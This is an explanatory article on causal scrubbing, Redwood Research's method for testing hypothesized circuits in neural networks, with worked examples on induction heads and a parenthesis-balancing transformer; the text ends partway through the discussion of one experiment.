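# Causal scrubbing tests of hypothesized circuits: induction heads, parenthesis balancing and the performance left unexplained

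## Circuits and the ways they were checked

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing explanations of how a neural network works inside. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. Redwood Research introduced it in December 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*, the main post in a series of four. An explanation of a network names the parts that matter for some behaviour and implicitly treats the rest as irrelevant. Causal scrubbing replaces every internal signal that should be replaceable if the explanation is correct, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

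Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, used causal scrubbing to test explanations of two small networks. A simple explanation of a mechanism called the induction head reproduced 35% of the performance, and a detailed explanation of a network that checks parentheses reproduced 72%. On this scale, 0% is the performance of a deliberately poor baseline and 100% is that of the original network. The meaning of these percentages depends on how the networks make predictions and how researchers measure them.

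### Tokens, logits and loss

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. At each position, it predicts the next token by giving every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

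Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and after "The cat sat on the" the model gave "mat" a logit of 2, "sofa" a logit of 1 and "roof" a logit of 0. Raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. Here the loss is 0.41 if the next token was "mat" and 2.41 if it was "roof". A model that put all its probability on the right token would have a loss of 0, while one that spread its probability evenly over the three would have a loss of 1.10. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an even spread would give a loss of 10.8.

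Researchers usually measure a model's performance by averaging this penalty over many tokens. Small differences in the average can matter in practice. When it falls by 0.4 nats, the probability the model assigns to the right token has typically risen by a factor of about 1.5.

### Inside a transformer

The networks are transformers, the design behind most modern language models. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the embedding. A series of layers then updates these vectors, and a final step, the unembedding, converts the last vector at each position into logits. A standard layer consists of an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied simplified transformers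 with at most two layers and no MLPs, because they had been much less successful at understanding MLPs.

Their account rests on the residual stream, a running sum that each position carries through the network. Every component reads the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back in. No component sits between the others and the output, so the last vector at a position is just

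final vector = embedding + output of component 1 + output of component 2 + …

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs separately. Researchers name a head by its layer and its position within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 1.5 is the sixth head of the second layer.

A head does its work in three steps. From the vector at each position it computes three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value, by multiplying with three matrices that the network learned in training. It then compares the query at the current position with the key at that position and at every earlier one. Each comparison is a dot product, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way, and softmax turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1. If three positions score 3, 0 and 0, their weights are 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. Finally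 the head takes the average of the values, using these weights, and one more matrix converts that average into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream:

output at position i = W_O × (sum over j of A_ij × W_V × x_j)

Here x_j is the vector at position j, W_V is the matrix that produces values, W_O is the output matrix, and A_ij is the weight that position i places on position j. Queries and keys determine where the head gets information, and values determine what information it moves. These two things can be studied separately, which is much of why attention heads are easier to interpret than MLPs.

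### What a circuit hypothesis claims

The word "circuit" came into this field from work on image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of a set of features the network computes and the weights that connect them. One example, from the vision network InceptionV1, is a group of neurons that detect curves by combining simpler curve detectors from an earlier layer. In language models the parts are more often attention heads, and the connections run through the residual stream. From here on, "circuit" means a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour.

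The standard example in language models is the one that Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer transformers. Take a passage in which the name "Dursley" has already occurred, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" turns up again, the model should expect "urs". Two heads in different layers produce that prediction:

1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, copies information about each token onto the position after it. The position of "urs" now holds a record that "D" came just before.
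2. A head in the second layer, the induction head, forms its query from the current token, "D", and its keys from those records. The query matches the key at "urs", so the head attends there.
3. The value at that position carries the token "urs" itself, and the head raises the logit of "urs".

One layer is not enough for induction, because a single head scores two positions using only the tokens at those positions, and the match depends on the token before one of them. Elhage and colleagues called the arrangement the minimal way to build an induction head and noted that some models match further back. A bug in their software had hidden such a case in the model they analysed. The corrected diagram shows that two of its induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

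A hypothesis about a circuit has to say which parts matter for the behaviour and what information each one carries. For the induction head, the simple version says that the query carries the current token, the key carries the token before the attended position, and the value carries the token at that position. It also implies that nothing else in the network contributes. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) later turned such claims into three formal criteria: the circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localised in the circuit, and the circuit should contain nothing superfluous.

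Olah and colleagues stressed that claims about circuits are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They also admitted that the field had not agreed on how to evaluate its results. They offered seven arguments for their curve detectors. For the last, they set the weights by hand and checked whether the result behaved like the original.

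### The three usual checks

By 2022, language model researchers relied mostly on three kinds of evidence. The easiest to gather is the attention pattern, the table of weights that a head places on each position. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, Elhage and colleagues saw their suspected induction heads attend to earlier copies of the token that was about to come next. They scaled each weight by the size of the value vector at that position, because a head with nothing to match often puts its weight on some default token and moves almost nothing from it. They acknowledged that a single well-known paragraph is weak evidence, so they also tested the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of English doesn't help there, and the heads still attended to the right positions. An attention pattern can show which positions a head takes information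 from, but not whether the model's prediction depends on that information.

Attribution extends the analysis to the output. Since the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear (apart from a rescaling step that researchers usually hold fixed), every logit is also a sum, with one term for each component. A logit of 2 for "mat" might be the sum of 0.5 from the embedding, 1.8 from one head and −0.3 from another. Elhage and colleagues used this decomposition to check that their induction heads raised the logits of the tokens the heads attended to.

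The results are less clear in larger models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined a head in a 40-layer model that attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in several languages. The head did not always raise the logit of the correct translation, and they guessed that later layers had to process its output first. Attribution measures a component's direct effect on the output and leaves out any effect that passes through other components. The same increase in logit can also reduce the loss by different amounts. In the three-token example, one extra unit of logit for "mat" cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.17 when "mat" is correct, while one extra unit for "roof" cuts it from 2.41 to 1.55 when "roof" is correct.

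Ablation is the only one of the three that interferes with the network. The researcher overwrites a component's output, runs the rest of the network as usual and sees how performance changes. There are three common choices of replacement. Imagine a head whose output is a single number, and a dataset of four inputs on which that number is 4, 0, −2 and 6. On the first input,

- zero ablation replaces the 4 with 0;
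- mean ablation replaces it with 2, the average over the dataset;
- resampling ablation replaces it with the head's output on another input chosen at random, so with 0, −2 or 6.

Redwood Research built causal scrubbing on the third kind, resampling, because a resampled output is one the component really produces, but it doesn't depend on the current input.

Ablations can test an explanation by removing the parts it says matter or by removing everything else. Nanda and Lieberum believed that a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) worked through a few key frequencies. Zeroing those frequencies raised the loss greatly, and zeroing random others had no effect. Other researchers traced how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, completes a sentence with the right name. They mean-ablated everything outside their proposed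 circuit to see what the circuit could do by itself.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads to test whether induction heads explain in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as the improvement in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which was about 0.4 nats in most of their models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all of this improvement. Removing other heads usually increased it, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from in-context learning. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, where the evidence was mainly correlational.

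Ablation can show that a component matters for a behaviour, but it is poorly suited to showing what information the component carries. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note this limit in a footnote to *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the Redwood work. The simple account of induction heads makes claims of this kind, about what goes into the queries, keys and values.

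### Redwood Research and the wish for one test

Redwood Research was young when it took up this problem. In October 2021 it described itself as a laboratory for applied alignment research, meaning practical work on getting AI systems to behave as their designers intend. It had ten staff, led by Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito. Its first project, which did not involve circuits, aimed to modify a language model that continues stories so that it would never describe someone getting injured. By July 2022 it had received over $9.4 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

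During 2022, Redwood Research's interpretability researchers studied induction, name completion in GPT-2 small, and the classification of parentheses. They were dissatisfied with the available ways of telling a good explanation from a bad one. Each research group devised its own tests. Olsson and colleagues gave six lines of evidence, each with a table of how strongly they thought it supported their claims. Meng and colleagues, who looked for where GPT-2 stores facts, replaced the activations of certain neurons and observed that the model then acted on the altered fact. Redwood argued that to assess such a result, a reader has to understand both the explanation and the phenomenon in depth and then use judgement. That is workable for a handful of papers by specialists, but it does not extend easily to large models, subtle behaviours or big teams.

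They wanted an equivalent of property-based testing in software engineering, in which a programmer states a property that a program should have and a tool automatically checks it on many inputs. The test had to distinguish better explanations from slightly worse ones and apply to most of the explanations that researchers propose. Because a fixed procedure would derive the replacements from the hypothesis, researchers could also run the test repeatedly as they worked, starting with a vague claim and checking how the score changed as they made it more precise.

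Redwood Research also had a practical motive for using causal scrubbing. It planned to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley that winter to explain model behaviours in parallel. Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* that the lack of a clear standard of evidence had been a big bottleneck for work on that scale, and that all serious results from the programme would have to go through causal scrubbing. They also said that the test can reject a hypothesis but never confirm one.

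In the same announcement, Shlegeris also warned that the group had picked its language-model behaviours because they looked easy to explain, and he doubted that they were typical. When the researchers had studied a more ordinary behaviour, how a model chooses between "is" and "was", they seemed to find a huge number of small effects and no neat algorithm. A poor score on one of the hand-picked behaviours is therefore more worrying than a poor score on a random one.

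The group used causal scrubbing to test two explanations in its December 2022 posts. One was for a small transformer trained to classify whether a string of parentheses is balanced, which the group had already reverse-engineered by older, ad hoc methods. The other was for induction heads in a two-layer attention-only language model, the type of network in which Elhage and colleagues had first described them.

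## How causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis

To test an explanation automatically, Redwood Research first had to translate it from words into a form a program can read. The program can then work out which activations (the values a network's components compute on a given input) to replace.

### The hypothesis as two graphs

Researchers can draw any computation as a graph in which each node computes one value and the arrows show which values feed into it. A formal hypothesis consists of two such graphs and a map between them:

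- G is the real computation. It starts from an example in the dataset, including its label, and ends in the number the researchers want to explain, which is usually the loss.
- I is the interpretation, a smaller graph whose nodes compute simple features of the input, such as whether a certain number is greater than 3.
- c is a map that pairs each node of I with its own node of G. Wherever an arrow connects two nodes in I, an arrow must also connect their partners in G.

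The hypothesis matches the input of I to the input of G, and the output of I to the output of G. It treats any node of G that has no match in I as unimportant. The interpretation can be a rule of thumb that sometimes gives the wrong answer, in which case the hypothesis implies that the network should fail on the same inputs.

The map pairs up nodes without translating between their values. A node of G may produce a vector of several hundred numbers, and the researcher doesn't have to explain how to read "greater than 3" from them. The test uses a feature only to group inputs, and inputs with the same value for that feature should have interchangeable activations at the matching node of G. Causal scrubbing therefore can't distinguish two features that group the dataset in the same way. If every number in the data is a whole number, for example, it can't distinguish "greater than 3" from "greater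 than 3.5".

Researchers can choose how much detail to put into I. Suppose a network sorts lists, and the interpretation is a single node that holds the sorted list. That hypothesis would pass whether the network used quicksort, mergesort or another algorithm. If the interpretation instead had a node for each intermediate step of quicksort, and the network used mergesort, the test should fail, as a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out.

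### Which activations may change places

Redwood Research's introductory example is a small network that receives three numbers and a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C each read the numbers, D combines their results, and a final node computes the log loss of D's answer against the label. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, D checks whether at least one of them is, and the third number and node C are unimportant.

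Two of the inputs are (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True). The three features have these values on them:

| Input | A: first number over 3? | B: second number over 3? | D: either one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6, 7, True) | yes | yes | yes |
| (8, 0, 4, True) | yes | no | yes |

Suppose the network is running on the first input. The hypothesis permits replacing A's activation with the one A produces on the second input, because the first number is over 3 in both inputs. It permits replacing D's activation for the same reason. It doesn't permit replacing B's, because 6 is over 3 and 0 isn't.

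Parts that the hypothesis treats as unimportant can take their values from any input, so C can run on a random example. The same applies to single arrows. Only the first number should matter to A, so A can receive the 5 from the first input and the 0 and 4 from the second. It then runs on (5, 0, 4), a combination that may not occur in the dataset.

### One input for every path

A component often feeds several later ones, and a hypothesis may treat it as important to some of them and irrelevant to others. In the simple account of induction heads, the first layer matters to the keys but not to the queries or values. A test of that claim must supply the first layer's usual information to the keys and unrelated information to the queries and values in the same run.

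Causal scrubbing solves this by unrolling G into a tree. Every path from the input to the output gets its own copy of the input and of the nodes along it. Replacing an activation then means changing the inputs at the ends of the branches that lead to it, which leaves the other branches unchanged.

The program doesn't have to build the tree. It starts at the output and works backwards, and for each value it needs, it chooses an input at random from those the hypothesis permits:

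```
scrubbed_loss:
    repeat many times:
        x = a random input from the dataset
        record scrub(output node of I, x)
    return the average of the recorded values

scrub(node n of I, reference input x):
    N = the node of G that c pairs with n
    if N is an input node:
        return the value of N on x
    r = one random input from the dataset
    for each node P that feeds N in G:
        if P is the partner of a node p that feeds n in I:
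            x2 = a random input on which p has the same value as on x
            value of P = scrub(p, x2)
        else:
            value of P = the ordinary activation of P on r
    return what N computes from these values
```

To follow one run, suppose we add two inputs, (1, 9, 2, True) and (2, 3, 9, False), to make a dataset of four, and the program picks (5, 6, 7, True) as its reference.

1. The last node needs a label, and the program draws any input with the same label. The label stays True.
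2. The last node also needs D's activation. Three inputs have at least one of their first two numbers over 3, as the reference does. The program draws (8, 0, 4, True), which becomes the reference for everything below D.
3. For A, the program needs an input whose first number is over 3, like the 8. It draws (5, 6, 7, True).
4. For B, it needs an input whose second number is not over 3, like the 0. It draws (2, 3, 9, False).
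5. For C, it takes any input and draws (1, 9, 2, True).
6. A keeps its first number, 5, and takes the others from a random input, so it might run on (5, 3, 9). B keeps its second number, 3, and might run on (1, 3, 2).

D then combines the activations of A on (5, 3, 9), B on (1, 3, 2) and C on (1, 9, 2). The second number was over 3 in the original run but isn't in the scrubbed run. The hypothesis allows this change because D only has to preserve whether either number is over 3. If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs yes and the loss barely changes.

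Now suppose the hypothesis is slightly wrong, and A really checks whether the first number is over 6. The network still classifies all four inputs correctly, because B responds to (5, 6, 7) and A responds to (8, 0, 4). But in the scrubbed run above, A doesn't respond to the 5 and B doesn't respond to the 3, so D outputs False when the label is True. This happens in one run in eight on average, because D's reference is (8, 0, 4) in a quarter of runs, and the program draws (5, 6, 7) for A in half of those.

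### Turning the loss into a percentage

The scrubbed loss means little by itself, so Redwood Research places it on a scale between two other losses. In Redwood Research's appendix to the main post, the formula is

loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − randomised loss) / (original loss − randomised loss) × 100%

The randomised loss is the original network's loss when the labels are shuffled, so that each output is scored against the label of another input. It is the natural baseline for having no explanation, because the hypothesis that the network's outputs are unrelated to its inputs would produce the same loss.

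Suppose the toy network always puts 95% of its probability on the answer it gives. Its loss is 0.05 nats when it is right and 3.00 when it is wrong. The original network is always right, so its loss is 0.05. The scrubbed model is wrong one time in eight, so its average loss is 0.42. With shuffled labels, the network would be wrong three times in eight, and its average loss would be 1.16. The hypothesis with the wrong threshold recovers (0.42 − 1.16) / (0.05 − 1.16), or 67%, of the loss.

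The result can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. A scrubbed loss of 1.50 would give −31%, because the scrubbed model would do worse than the network does with shuffled labels. If the original network's loss were higher, a scrubbed model could also beat it and score over 100%. Redwood Research warns that the figure isn't very meaningful as a fraction and describes it as a convenience for comparing losses. The figure also depends on the baseline, and the randomised loss is easy to beat. Always giving 75% probability to True would produce a loss of 0.56 on the toy dataset, far below the randomised loss of 1.16.

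The formula compares averages over the dataset, not the network's answers on individual inputs. Redwood Research preferred this because some of what a network does may be noise. A test that required the same answer on every input would also require an explanation of that noise, so even a randomly initialised network that does nothing interesting would need a detailed explanation. But when only averages are compared, improvements on some inputs can hide damage on others, which is one way a false hypothesis can pass, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows.

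### Why replacements come from other inputs

When researchers call a component unimportant, they probably mean that later components make no use of how its output varies from one input to the next, though they may need the output to look the way it usually does. Resampling fits this claim closely because it removes only the output's connection to the current input. Researchers rarely mean that the network makes no use of the output at all, which would be false for almost any network, since replacing the output with enormous numbers would break it.

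Replacing a component's output with zero or its mean tests a different claim, in effect whether a slightly altered network would still work. One problem is that the component may never produce these values. For example, if its outputs lie on a circle, their mean is at the centre, which is off the circle. Training did not determine how the rest of the network should respond to such a value.

That makes the effect on measured performance unpredictable. Redwood Research describes a network that predicts a number and happens to predict higher when one unimportant component is set to its mean. Suppose the shift is 2 and the correct answer is 10. If the network normally guesses 11, mean ablation raises the error from 1 to 3, so the component looks useful. The same component looks harmful on data where the network guesses 8, because mean ablation corrects the guess to 10.

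Replacing a component's output with zero or its mean also removes variation, which can hide the component's role. Suppose a network with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but when M2 is off, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's average output is 0, zero ablation and mean ablation both have the same effect as dropping out M2. The network switches to M3, the loss hardly changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that M2 does nothing. If M2's output is instead taken from another input, the network does not switch to M3. It uses the misleading output, and its performance drops significantly.

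*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) agrees that zero is an arbitrary value but treats mean ablation and resampling as equally principled. Both keep the network closer to its usual activations than zero ablation does, and both remove only information that varies across the dataset. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) acknowledges that zero ablation is arbitrary but still uses it for its main experiments, which it repeats with mean ablation as a check.

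Resampling isn't inherently neutral either, according to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which measures each replacement on a scale set by a component's values on two paired inputs, one true and one false. If the value is 4 on the true input, which the network is reading, and 6 on the false one, then 4 is a dose of +1, 6 is −1 and the midpoint, 5, is 0. Replacing the activation with zero is a dose of +5, far beyond either real value. The effect of resampling depends on where the replacements come from. If the component averages about zero on the inputs they are drawn from, resampling amounts to zero ablation plus noise.

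Causal scrubbing draws its replacement activations from the dataset on which it measures the loss, so the choice of dataset partly determines how disruptive the replacements are. It can also give D a combination of activations that no single input would produce, even if each activation is ordinary by itself.

### The most random inputs that fit the hypothesis

The appendix also proves that causal scrubbing chooses its replacements so that the features feeding any one node of the interpretation appear together as often on the scrambled inputs as they do on real data. In the toy dataset, each of the four yes/no combinations of A's and B's features occurs in a quarter of the inputs, and D's node receives each combination equally often in scrubbed runs.

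Many ways of choosing inputs for the tree would have that property. Causal scrubbing uses the one with maximum entropy, which means the most random. It keeps the relationships that the hypothesis treats as important and destroys as many others as it can. The proof moves through the tree from the output to the inputs. At each node, let X be the features that feed it, Y the feature it computes from them, and Z everything on the branches beside it. Because Y depends only on X, the entropies satisfy

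H(X, Z) = H(X) + H(Y, Z) − H(Y) − I(X; Z | Y)

The property above fixes H(X) and H(Y), and the previous step of the proof maximized H(Y, Z). The last term measures how much information X and Z share once Y is known. This term can't be negative, so the total is largest when the term is zero. The algorithm makes it zero by drawing new inputs for a node based only on Y.

The entropy can also measure how specific a hypothesis is. The total randomness of the scrambled inputs equals the entropy of the interpretation's output plus the information that each of its nodes discards. In the toy example, D's node receives two independent yes-or-no answers, which carry 2 bits of information. Its output carries only 0.81 bits, so it discards 1.19 bits. A hypothesis whose features discard more information permits more scrambling and is easier to refute.

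When several unimportant nodes feed the same important one, researchers must decide whether they all take their activations from one random input or each from a different one. Redwood Research uses one shared input for each important node, because otherwise the result would depend on whether an attention layer was drawn as one node or as a separate node for each head. Sampling the inputs separately would be a more specific hypothesis, which researchers can test by redrawing the graphs.

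### Splitting a component into prediction and residual

Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs on which a feature has exactly the same value. That works for yes-or-no features. If a component tracks a continuous quantity, hardly any two inputs match exactly, so there is little to swap and the test is weak.

Researchers can often get round this by rewriting G. Any graph is acceptable as long as it gives the same output as the original on every input in the dataset. Suppose they believe that they can predict an MLP's output with a formula, φ. They can write

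MLP(x) = φ(x) + (MLP(x) − φ(x))

An MLP's output can always be written as φ(x) plus a residual, however bad the formula φ is. The hypothesis is that only φ(x) matters, so the test replaces the residual with one from a random input. If φ predicts 4.0 and the real output is 4.1, the residual is 0.1. Replacing it with a residual of −0.2 from another input gives 3.8, a small change. If φ predicts 1.0 instead, the residual is 3.1 and contains most of what the MLP computed, so replacing it will probably damage the network's performance. Researchers can use the same method to test a claim that a feature occupies only certain directions of an activation. They split the activation into the part along those directions and the rest, and resample the rest.

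Because G can be rewritten, a table listing the right output for every input would also be an acceptable version of it, but the table would reveal nothing about how the network works. Chan and colleagues called the rewriting step one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. Redwood Research also acknowledged that it is inconsistent to insist on exact matches when swapping activations but accept hypotheses that recover less than all of the performance. It had experimented with a looser version in which a hypothesis assigns probabilities to swaps, so that near matches could count, but several conceptual questions remained open.

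### Why the test can be slow

The program has to follow every path through the interpretation separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. Each component in a transformer can read the output of every earlier one, so adding a component to the interpretation can double the number of paths. An interpretation with 10 components can have up to 1,024 paths, and one with 20 can have more than a million. In the comments on the main post, Redwood Research confirmed this exponential worst case and mentioned several efforts to fix it.

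The compute needed depends on the size of the interpretation I, not the size of the network, because an unimportant component needs only an ordinary run on one random input. So small interpretations are manageable. The most detailed interpretation of the parenthesis checker combines up to 51 inputs in a single run.

The dataset imposes another limit, because the more specific a feature is, the fewer inputs share it. Redwood Research's example is a web page with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317, and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. There is probably only one such page, so the program can only replace an activation with itself.

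### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced a similar test earlier, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). It also starts with a network, a simpler program and a proposed match between their parts. It then uses interchange interventions, which set part of a computation to the value it has on a different input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats these interventions as the same operation that others call activation patching or resampling ablation.

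Geiger's method and causal scrubbing use the simpler program differently. Suppose the program adds three numbers by first adding two of them, and the hypothesis is that a certain layer of the network holds that first sum. On the input (1, 2, 3), the first sum is 3 and the answer is 6. On (4, 5, 6), the first sum is 9. Geiger's method puts the 9 into the program's run on (1, 2, 3), which gives 12, then copies the layer's activation from (4, 5, 6) into the network's run on (1, 2, 3) and checks whether the network also outputs 12. Causal scrubbing only swaps activations between inputs with the same first sum, so it would copy in the layer's activation from (2, 1, 8), where the first sum is also 3, and check that the network still outputs 6. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes causal scrubbing's interventions as behaviour-preserving.

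In *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) restated causal scrubbing in their own framework, where the test reduces to three variables: the input, the output, and whether scrubbing is on. They noted that scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the proposed circuit, but never on the simpler program, which is used only to choose the replacement inputs.

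Interchange interventions can reject a hypothesis that causal scrubbing accepts. If an interpretation says that every node stores the whole input, no two different inputs agree on any feature, so causal scrubbing replaces nothing and the hypothesis recovers 100%. Geiger's method would reject it, because the program has to predict the network's new answer after a swap and this one never computes an answer.

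In other cases causal scrubbing is the stricter test, because it gives each path its own input. Take a network whose input feeds B and C, where B also feeds C, and both feed the output. Each of the three paths can carry a different input in the unrolled tree. In the ordinary graph, replacing B and C makes the output depend only on those two activations, so it can mix at most two inputs. A hypothesis can therefore pass every swap in the ordinary graph and still fail causal scrubbing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three related methods and full causal abstraction as the strictest. That ranking holds for the interpretation that stores everything, but not for the network with three paths.

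In practice, both tests usually judge a hypothesis by the network's final output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) criticises this because neither test directly checks that the explanation's intermediate steps match the network's. In the extreme case of a network that always gives the same answer, an interpretation could include any number of invented steps and still pass both tests.

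## The parenthesis checker: from 93% to 72%

The parenthesis checker, a small transformer, suited a trial of causal scrubbing because a short program can do the same job and Redwood Research's team already had a detailed account of how the network does it. The researchers wanted to know whether the test would reveal mistakes in that account.

The transformer has three layers, each with two attention heads and an MLP. It reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and estimates the probability that the string is balanced, meaning that all its parentheses pair up, each opening one with a later closing one. `(())` and `()()` are balanced, and `())(` isn't. The network gives its answer at a start marker in position 0, and the parentheses begin at position 1. Unlike in a language model, each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.

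The training data consisted of 100,000 strings. About 92% were random strings with an even number of parentheses, and the researchers raised the share of balanced strings to about 26%. The rest were special cases, such as strings of odd length, and adversarial strings that other models had misclassified. Chan and colleagues ran their experiments only on the random strings, where the network is 99.99% accurate and has a loss of 0.0003. The network performs poorly on the adversarial strings, and a low loss is easier to explain on data where the network achieves it.

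### Two tests for a string

One way to check a string is to read it from right to left while tracking a height. The height starts at 0, rises by 1 at each closing parenthesis and falls by 1 at each opening one. The string is balanced if the height ends at 0 and never drops below 0. Chan and colleagues call the first condition the count test, because it holds when the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the second the horizon test.

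Their account of the network uses proportions, which contain the same information. For each position, take the part of the string from there to the end and work out what share of its parentheses are opening ones. The string passes the count test if the share at position 1 is exactly 0.5. It passes the horizon test if the share is at most 0.5 at every position. For `())(`, the shares are:

| Position | Parenthesis | From here to the end | Share of opening parentheses |
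|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | `())(` | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 2 | `)` | `))(` | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 3 | `)` | `)(` | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 4 | `(` | `(` | 1/1 = 1.00 |

The string passes the count test, because the share at position 1 is 0.50, but it fails the horizon test at position 4, where the last parenthesis opens and nothing follows to close it. A correct program needs both tests, because the string `()))`, with shares of 0.25, 0, 0 and 0, passes the horizon test and fails the count test.

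The network also seems to check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. This check is redundant, since any string that starts with a closing one fails at least one of the two tests. For example, `)(()` has equal numbers of both kinds, but the share at position 2 is 2/3. The researchers found that the network makes this check in the same place as the count test, so they combined the two into an extended count test. A string passes it if it has equal numbers of both kinds and starts with an opening parenthesis.

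### The account before the test

In earlier, unpublished work, the researchers had assigned each of these steps to a part of the network:

1. Head 0.0 computes the share of opening parentheses from each position to the end.
2. The MLPs in the first two layers turn the shares into yes-or-no answers. At position 1 they compute the extended count test, and at every position they compute whether the horizon test holds there.
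3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the extended count test from position 1 to position 0.
4. Head 2.1 checks whether the horizon test holds at all positions and writes the result to position 0.

Head 0.0 can compute a share because attention takes averages. From an opening parenthesis, it attends about equally to that position and all later ones, whatever they contain. It adds a vector h_open for each opening parenthesis it attends to and a vector h_close for each closing one, and these point in almost exactly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is −0.995, where −1 would be exactly opposite). If the share of opening parentheses is p, the output is about

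p × h_open + (1 − p) × h_close ≈ (2p − 1) × (h_open − h_close) / 2

So p determines the output's position along a single line. On `())(`, the multiplier 2p − 1 is 0 at position 1 and 1 at position 4, where the string fails the horizon test.

Part of this account came from reading attention patterns, and later theoretical work gives reasons to be careful with them. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studied transformers on Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets. It found that even a two-layer transformer with a very simple first layer can perform perfectly with many different attention patterns, as long as it satisfies a loose "balance condition". The attention pattern alone therefore reveals little about the algorithm.

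The researchers had also measured the direct effects of heads 2.0 and 2.1 on the answer. For each string, they kept one head's output at position 0, took all other inputs to the final step from random strings, and averaged the resulting predictions. They plotted the two heads' effects against each other. If the account was right, the strings should have formed four groups, according to which of the two tests they passed.

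Two of the groups came out as expected. Both heads pushed balanced strings towards "balanced", and only head 2.0 objected to strings that failed only the extended count test. The other groups did not fit:

- Strings that fail only the horizon test, such as `())(`, should have looked balanced to head 2.0. For about half of them, it pushed towards "unbalanced".
- Strings that fail both tests should have looked unbalanced to head 2.1. For some of them, it pushed towards "balanced".

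The account was therefore wrong or incomplete before any scrubbing, though the plot did not show how much this mattered for the network's performance.

### What 0% means here

The 0% mark is the network's loss with shuffled labels, which is 4.30 here. With 26% of strings balanced, a shuffled label differs from the network's answer about 39% of the time, and the network is so confident that each mismatch has a loss of about 11 nats.

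The researchers ran each experiment on 2,000 scrubbed inputs. They began with a broad hypothesis and made it more specific, more accurate or both:

| Experiment | Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 run the count test; head 2.1 runs the horizon test | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | 1a with the extended count test | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
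| 2a | 1b, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 use head 0.0's output at position 1 | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| 2b | 2a, and the output follows the formula above | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | 1b, and head 2.1 combines a separate answer from each position | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | 3a with an adjusted share | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | 88% |
| 3c | 3a, with the input at each position split into four parts | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 84% | 87% |
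| 3d | 3a, with the input at each position split into two parts | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 81% | 87% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | 82% |

### A wrong feature that scored 88%

Experiment 1a deliberately left out the start-open check. Its hypothesis was that only heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 directly affect the final answer, that 1.0 and 2.0 run the plain count test, and that 2.1 runs the horizon test.

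Suppose the reference input is the balanced string `(())`. The scrubbed model runs on other strings instead. It might run head 1.0 on `())(` and head 2.0 on `)(()`, because both have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. It might run head 2.1 on `()))`, which passes the horizon test, and take all other inputs to the final step from a random string such as `((((`. None of these four strings is balanced, but if the hypothesis is right, the network should still output "balanced".

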